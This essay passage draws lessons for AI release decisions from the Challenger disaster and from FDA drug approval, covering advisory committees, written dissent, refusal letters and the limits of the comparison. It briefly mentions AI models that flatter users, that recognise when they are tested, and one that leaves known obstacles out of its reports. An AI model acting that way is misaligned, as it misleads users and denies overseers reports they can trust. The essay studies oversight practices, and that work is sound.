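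*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how an organisation can come to treat warning signs as acceptable. In January 1986, a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Hot gas was not supposed to damage these seals under the original design, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and decided that the seals still had a safety margin, and the flights continued. As more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of the people involved were following the rules and believed the risk was acceptable.

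The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, on which booster seals had leaked. NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive because a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The engineers felt they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and their own managers overruled them.

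The evidence linking cold to seal damage was clearer than it looked before the Challenger launch. The engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with seal damage. A presidential commission later added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300.

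OpenAI seems to have handled the incidents before the Hugging Face break-in in a similar way. Staff let suspicious activity continue, then resumed the tests after a server crash. Each decision may have seemed reasonable, but together they allowed a serious problem to go on.

Like small gains in capability, small declines in safety can add up from version to version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If each of five updates made a model 5 per cent more likely to misbehave, the final version would be about 28 per cent more likely to misbehave than the original, even though no single update looked alarming.

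The comparison with the shuttle has limits. Shuttle flights used much the same seal design, so damage on one flight was evidence about the next. A new AI model can behave differently from its predecessor, so earlier releases are a weaker guide. The shuttle engineers also had a clear original standard, while AI companies often have none for faults such as flattery. Finally, a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle. It is therefore reasonable to accept somewhat more doubt about a hosted model than about a shuttle or a model with public weights.

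Vaughan's explanation also fits some of the AI cases poorly. NASA held its required reviews before the launch, but Microsoft skipped a required review in India. Finally, people remember warnings that proved right, and nobody has published a count of how often testers doubted a model that turned out to be harmless. A handful of known cases therefore cannot show whether AI companies' standards are slipping.

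### Signs an outsider can look for

None of these signs proves that a release was unsafe, but each is a reason to ask the company for more evidence:

- **The company fixes the launch date before testing is finished.** Staff said OpenAI planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew the test results.
- **Outside testers report having little time or only an early copy.** METR described its testing of o3 as short.
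- **A fault could improve the score that the company cites.** Users' approval of the April 2025 update could not rule out flattery.
- **A trial starts before the agreed review.** Microsoft's test in India reached users before the joint safety board had considered it.
- **The system card is late, or a label is the reason for its absence.** Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
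- **The company explains an unclear rule only when it releases the model.** OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex.
- **A later account includes warnings that an earlier one left out.** OpenAI mentioned its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only in its second explanation.
- **Safety staff leave, and the company won't say which rule they broke.** This is a weak sign by itself, because OpenAI may have had good reasons for the October dismissals that it cannot publish.

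## How the US drug regulator handles inconclusive evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, often on thin or contradictory evidence. Its officials do not profit from the drugs they judge, and selling a new drug without their approval is generally illegal. The agency also publishes much of its reasoning, so outsiders can study how it decided close cases and sometimes learn whether it was right.

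### The burden of proof

Since 1962, US law has required a company to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug works, and to show that the drug is safe enough for its intended use. An inconclusive trial therefore counts against the drug, as an inconclusive safety test would count against an AI model under a rule that models must be "shown not dangerous" before release.

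Congress passed the 1962 law after the thalidomide disaster. A company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States in 1960. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could not show that the drug was harmful, but she found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. While the company was trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

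For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. At the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two independent trials. Marty Makary, who became head of the agency in 2025 and has since resigned, reduced the default from two main trials to one, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA had already approved many drugs on one trial with other supporting evidence, but it still leaves less protection against a lucky result.

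### From application to decision

A drug company pays for and runs the trials, but it has to register the drug with the FDA before testing it on people. Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the agency sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. When the company applies for approval, FDA specialists in medicine, statistics, toxicology and other fields assess the application. They often reanalyse individual patients' data instead of relying on the company's summary. A standard review takes about ten months and a priority review about six, usually after a 60-day initial check.

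Reviewers summarize the main considerations in a benefit-risk framework, a table with four rows: the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. For each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. The framework has no formula for combining the rows. In a close case, it mainly helps show why the agency might accept weak evidence for a drug that treats a fatal disease with no existing treatment, but reject similar evidence for a drug that treats a mild disease with several existing treatments.

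In difficult cases, the FDA can call a public meeting of an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that usually includes patient or consumer representatives. The company and the agency's reviewers each submit a briefing paper, which the FDA publishes at least two working days before the meeting. Both sides present their case, and members of the public speak. The committee then votes on questions written by the FDA, but the agency does not have to follow the result. Members vote at the same time, so they cannot copy one another, and then explain their votes.

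The head of the FDA office responsible for the drug usually makes the decision, but the director of a whole centre can take over a contentious case. Staff who disagree can appeal through their managers and eventually to the commissioner, who runs the agency.

Federal law also protects the written record of disagreement within the FDA. Once a scientific review is final, neither the reviewer nor a manager may alter it. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish a summary that describes disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. An official who rejects the team's conclusions must explain why. A senior official can still overrule everyone else, but cannot present the decision as unanimous.

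### Refusals that list what is missing

When the FDA cannot approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and often recommends how to fix them. The company can then run another trial, correct a manufacturing fault, or give up. In a borderline case, the letter gives the company a list of specific tasks to address the FDA's doubts.

American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development Impacts of Recent FDA Regulatory Efforts* counts 157 of these letters for novel products over a decade in which the agency approved just under 56 such products a year, or about one letter for every three or four approvals. The ratio understates how many drugs the rules hold back, because companies abandon many long before they apply. Some drugs that receive a letter win approval later, so the ratio also overstates permanent rejections.

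### Approval before the evidence is complete

The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For example, it can approve a cancer drug that shrinks tumours before anyone knows whether the drug helps people live longer. The agency introduced this route, called accelerated approval, in 1992 after AIDS activists protested that patients were dying while it waited for better data.

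The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Companies have a weak incentive to finish the trial, since they can sell the drug in the meantime. The agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and speeds up withdrawal.

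Drugs approved in the ordinary way often come with commitments to do follow-up studies too. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments and had submitted another eight for review. An AI company that releases a model on the promise of later testing faces the same temptation to delay, and there is usually no regulator to enforce the promise.

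### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Two studies found that the FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs and devices from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency followed the advice in 78 per cent of cases. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of these, 298 could be compared with a later decision, and the agency followed the advice in 88 per cent of them.

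The table separates positive and negative votes. The figures from Zhang and colleagues include new uses and safety measures, while those from Daval and colleagues cover only new drugs.

| Study | When the researchers checked | Positive votes followed | Negative votes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Within about a year | 77% | 81% |
| Daval and colleagues | After one year | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
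| Daval and colleagues | November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The FDA went against its advisory committees' favourable and unfavourable votes at nearly the same rate, 23 and 19 per cent respectively, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). Zhang and colleagues reported that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of the disagreements, but that figure overstates the agency's caution because the committees had cast far more favourable votes than unfavourable ones.

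Some of the strict decisions also only delayed approval. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA initially turned down 48 new products after favourable votes and later approved 29 of them.

In the longer follow-up by Daval and colleagues, a third of the drugs that received a negative vote were eventually approved. The median wait for those drugs was 700 days, compared with 74 days for approved drugs that had received a positive vote. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so these approvals did not necessarily overrule the committee. But the FDA held second committee votes on only eight drugs, all of which it approved.

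The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this pattern as an attempt to protect the agency's reputation, but the vote counts cannot show a motive. Frequent agreement also does not prove that committees have much influence. As Daval and colleagues point out, advisers may be predicting the FDA's decision, or the agency may arrange a meeting to favour the answer it wants.

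The FDA seems least bound by its advisers' votes when the evidence is least clear. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided. In the second study, five votes were tied, and the FDA approved four of those drugs. The FDA also departed from its advisers' recommendations after 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, such as new warnings, and was more lenient than they advised in 12 of those cases.

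Sometimes the agency knows more than its advisers. In 2019, an advisory committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for a larger trial of the blood cancer drug selinexor. The FDA approved it anyway, partly on early data from that trial, which were confidential, so nobody outside could check the agency's reasoning at the time. Some doctors objected, and one critic put the rate of fatal side effects at 8.9 per cent. The larger trial later succeeded, which supports the FDA's judgment about the drug's benefit.

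### Eteplirsen

The following four cases show what each part of the FDA's procedure contributes when people disagree. They are well known because they were contentious, so they are a poor guide to how the agency treats an ordinary application.

Eteplirsen is a treatment for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which muscles waste away for lack of a protein called dystrophin. The main study had only 12 participants, and its longer-term results came from comparing them with records of untreated boys. Boys who wanted to stay in the study might have tried harder in the walking test than the untreated boys did.

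In April 2016, dozens of patients, relatives and doctors urged the advisory committee to support eteplirsen. The committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the study did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. It also voted 7 to 6 against the case for accelerated approval, which rested on the amount of dystrophin in the boys' muscles.

The FDA then asked for more muscle samples. In 12 boys, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level after 48 weeks. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, thought this increase was reasonably likely to help patients. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, thought there was no good evidence that so small an amount would help them, and appealed.

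An internal board examined the dispute, and the commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision stand. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2016 and published the appeal along with the reviews. Readers learned that Woodcock had raised the company's need for money to continue its research. That would be a questionable reason to think a drug works, and the public would probably not have known about it without the written dissent.

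The company missed a 2021 deadline for the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing the drug, which at launch cost about $300,000 a year for a typical patient.

### Aducanumab

Biogen developed aducanumab to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large, nearly identical trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. When Biogen added data collected before the halt, one trial showed that a high dose slowed decline by 22 per cent, while the other still showed no benefit.

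The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but an agency statistician argued that the two trials together did not show that the drug worked. Unusually, Biogen and the FDA jointly wrote the briefing paper for the advisory committee. It included the statistician's objections but did not clearly separate the company's case from the agency's assessment of it.

In November 2020, the committee rejected the main argument almost unanimously. Asked whether the positive trial was strong evidence by itself, one member said yes, eight said no, and two were uncertain. Asked whether it could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, none said yes, ten said no, and one was uncertain.

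The FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021 on a different basis, its reduction of amyloid. Officials had said at the meeting that they were not using amyloid as a stand-in for benefit, so the committee never voted on the argument the FDA used to approve the drug. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later helped write the study by Daval and colleagues, so he was not a neutral observer, but the study's counts come from public records.

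In the main trials, about a third of people on the high dose of aducanumab developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Even after the drug was approved, Medicare, the US health programme for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial years before it was due to finish, so nobody will learn from that trial whether aducanumab worked.

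The agency's argument about amyloid looks somewhat better now than it did in 2021, because a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023 after a unanimous committee vote. But in 2021 the agency could have put the new argument to its advisers before relying on it. Its decision resembles an AI company changing its definition of a capability threshold after seeing the test results. The new definition may be better, but the people who judged the evidence under the old one have not endorsed it.

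### MDMA-assisted therapy

Lykos Therapeutics applied to sell the psychedelic drug MDMA as an aid to psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the second of two main trials, 71 per cent of the people who had therapy with MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 48 per cent of those who had therapy with a placebo.

However, most participants could tell which treatment they had received, because MDMA has obvious effects. People may expect to improve if they know they got the drug, and be disappointed if they know they didn't. Researchers also had not recorded some safety data, including effects such as euphoria that would have helped the FDA judge how likely people were to abuse the drug. There were also allegations of misconduct, including a therapist's sexual contact with a participant in an earlier trial.

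In June 2024 the advisory committee voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment was effective and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA refused approval in August and asked for another large trial. Supporters objected that people with a serious disorder and few good treatments would have to wait years.

The problem was similar to the one that arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Repeating the same trial with more people would have made the figures more precise without removing the bias. Another trial would therefore be useful only if it was designed to reduce, or at least measure, the effect of participants' expectations.

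The FDA is still considering psychedelic drugs for mental health disorders. It held a meeting on them in September 2026, according to *This Week at FDA*, a news column from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne that makes muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin. In May 2023 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 6 in favour of accelerated approval. FDA reviewers opposed it, partly because they doubted that the shortened protein was a reliable sign of benefit. Peter Marks, director of the centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them and approved Elevidys in June for boys aged four and five who could walk.

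That autumn, a trial of 125 boys missed its main goal, an improvement in movement after a year. Some secondary measures, such as the time boys took to stand up, favoured the treatment. In June 2024, Marks went against his reviewers' advice and relied on these measures to widen approval to people aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. He did not call a second committee meeting.

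In 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. The FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments in July. Sarepta first refused and then agreed. About a week later, the agency let it resume supplying patients who could walk. In November, the FDA withdrew its approval for patients who could not walk and added its most serious type of warning.

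The reviewers' main objection concerned the treatment's benefits, and the deaths do not prove them right about that. But the boys who died belonged to the group that Marks had added on the weakest evidence. A doctor cannot remove a gene therapy from a patient who has received it, just as a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. In both cases, follow-up can protect future users but does much less for people already affected.

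### Fewer committees and different panels

The FDA now makes many decisions without a public vote. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. A 2007 law requires the agency either to consult a committee about a new active ingredient or to explain why it did not, and it now usually gives a short explanation.

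Daval and colleagues found that the number of drug committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Meetings are expensive and easy cases do not need them, but it is hard to believe that difficult cases became that much rarer.

Makary distanced himself further from the committees. RAPS's *FDA budget proposal* describes his preference for small expert panels on scientific questions. In April 2026 the agency also asked Congress to remove industry representatives from the committees, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s budget proposal include policy wish list* (2026).

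FDA advisory panels still vote in public. One met in July 2026 to vote on treatments for Duchenne and melanoma. Another met that month to consider peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell for purposes such as healing injuries. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reports that the panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. According to RAPS, FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting. The value of a public vote depends on how the voters are chosen, and the same would be true of any panel on AI.

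### The dispute over publishing refusals

Until recently, the public rarely saw a complete response letter unless the FDA later approved the drug. Companies gave their own accounts of the refusals. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* cites a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given.

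In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters. In September it released another 89 and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them, including letters about drugs it had not approved.

The policy has since stopped and started repeatedly:

- In April 2026, an unnamed drug company asked the FDA to notify companies before publishing a letter and give them ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. The agency paused publication that month.
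- In July, Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* reported that the agency had resumed publication days after confirming the pause.
- On 2 October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) listed the letters first in a plan for greater openness.
- On 12 November, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that publication appeared to have stopped again.

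Companies worry that the letters reveal trade secrets. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he had decided against publishing them because the agency lacked the staff to remove confidential details. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The agency planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to clarify and expand its discretion to publish the letters, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

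The FDA has no permanent leader to settle the matter. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect it to go without one for the rest of President Trump's term. A new commissioner can drop a policy that depended on a predecessor's support, but changing the law on written dissent would take an act of Congress.

### Parts of the procedure that AI companies could copy

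AI companies could adopt some of these practices without a new law. A company could write down the questions a release depends on, give an outside panel its own case for release and an independent assessment, and publish the panel's votes. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI could have asked a panel whether the model's tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports justified a delay. The company could still have released the model against the panel's advice, but it would have had to explain why.

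Some evidence about AI models is too dangerous to discuss in public. The FDA occasionally holds meetings in private, as it did for two of the 409 that Daval and colleagues studied. An AI panel could do the same for sensitive evidence and publish its questions, votes and general reasons.

Independent review of AI models would require more access than most outside evaluators get. FDA reviewers can demand the underlying data and reach their own conclusions, while an AI evaluator usually sees only what the developer agrees to show it. The FDA is not completely independent either, because drug companies' fees pay for much of its review work. But those companies cannot choose their reviewers or end the arrangement when they dislike the result.

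Written dissent would be the easiest practice to copy. A company could treat each safety assessment as its writer's own work, forbid managers to edit it afterwards, and require the chief executive to answer it in writing.

A refusal letter could also help. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". A letter in the FDA's style would have listed the failed tests, the required results and what a later version had to show. Outsiders could have checked GPT-6.2 Astra against that list.

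In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, argues for learning from the FDA. Its related *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that review before sale places the burden on the manufacturer, whereas enforcement after the fact leaves poorly funded groups to uncover harm that has often already happened. The institute thinks even documentation requirements like the FDA's would be a major improvement, partly because they would give regulators something to enforce later.

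AI Now also wants regulators to assess both whether AI systems are safe and whether they work. This would make close decisions easier to judge. The FDA can accept a serious side effect because it knows roughly how much good a drug does. AI companies often cite a model's benefits in general terms, without measuring them well enough to weigh them against a small chance of catastrophe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

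Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a government veto, and argue that each part strengthens the other. Companies run rigorous trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. They also have a reason to cooperate, since their future profits depend on the same agency approving their next drugs. A voluntary AI panel would lack this influence over companies.

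Carpenter and Ezell also list conditions that make the system work for medicines. Frontier AI meets few of them well.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A specific molecule | A model that developers and users can modify |
| Identifiable companies | Known firms apply for approval | Few leading developers, but cheaper methods could bring in many more |
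| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, that researchers can count | Some harms that nobody has seen or imagined |
| Visible testing | Companies register human trials | Companies can test in private and document it poorly |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors help expose illegal products | Large training runs may be detectable, but small changes may not |
| Supporting institutions | Established medical professions and standards | Few equivalents so far |

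A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so data from thousands of patients all concern one product. By contrast, Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 several times within months of its release, and a customer can give a model new tools in an afternoon. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes require a new review. If it required too few reviews, its approvals would soon be out of date, but if it required too many, developers might put off fixing faults.

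Drug reviewers also have endpoints that most specialists accept, such as survival. That agreement broke down quickly in the Duchenne and Alzheimer's cases, where companies substituted less direct measurements. Most tests for dangerous AI capabilities are similarly indirect, and many cannot be confirmed by anything like a later trial, because it would be unethical to wait and see whether a model causes a pandemic.

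Carpenter and Ezell add that testers tend to examine dangers they have already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests of housing finance did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A failed drug is also fairly harmless in storage, while an unreleased model could be stolen or cause harm during testing. Approval before sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would also need power over training and internal use, which is much more intrusive.

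Some of this has changed since 2024. California now requires large developers to publish test summaries, and OpenAI has let in outside assessors. These measures make testing more visible, but no US agency has general power to keep a model off the market until its developer proves it is safe.

### The case against a drug-style regulator

Delaying a good drug can cost money and also lead to the deaths of patients it would have saved, most of whom nobody can identify. Harm from a drug the FDA should have refused is much easier to see, so officials may be too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. His critics replied that the number was already falling, and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless.

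AI companies have the opposite incentive, because a delay costs them sales while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. A regulator that errs towards caution might offset that bias or overcorrect for it.

The FDA's timetable would be too slow for AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and two successors by November. A ten-month review that began on Fable 5's launch day would have lasted until April 2027. Security teams would meanwhile have waited for tools to fix their software, while attackers might have found comparable models elsewhere. Developers might also respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, which would give everyone less time to adapt to each one.

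The comparison can also support more caution for AI than for medicine. A patient who takes a risky drug usually accepts the danger in return for a possible benefit, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease have not agreed to the risk. A dying patient may reasonably want a drug with only weak evidence behind it, but that does not justify exposing strangers to similar uncertainty.

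In 2026 the libertarian Cato Institute argued that a regulator with the power to approve models could use it to punish companies the government disliked, and that large firms could capture the regulator. But it considered the informal system that had developed in Washington worse in some ways. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, it used export controls that nobody had expected, published no expert assessment and offered no clear way to appeal. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but acknowledges that the FDA at least has an established process tied to specific risks. It wants Congress to set narrow rules, with checks on the officials who apply them.

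The FDA's recent history supports part of this criticism. Senior officials have overruled reviewers, and the agency has consulted fewer public committees and changed its policy on refusal letters several times in a year. A formal procedure did not prevent any of this, but it made much of it visible to outsiders, who see little of most decisions inside AI companies.

Supporters of approval regulation differ over how soon to introduce it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation should be seriously considered, but sets out groundwork that governments should do before applying it to frontier models.

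The FDA acquired its powers gradually. The 1906 law it first enforced let officials act only after a product was on sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1916 the government fined Clark Stanley $20 because his snake oil was mainly mineral oil. Congress did not require companies to submit evidence of safety before sale until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. It added a requirement for evidence of effectiveness only after the thalidomide disaster.

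Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with governments learning from reporting rules and better tests before they consider a veto. They also recognise that this approach is dangerous, because drug regulators could learn from disasters only when those disasters ended and left a functioning society to respond, and the worst outcomes people fear from AI might not end that way.
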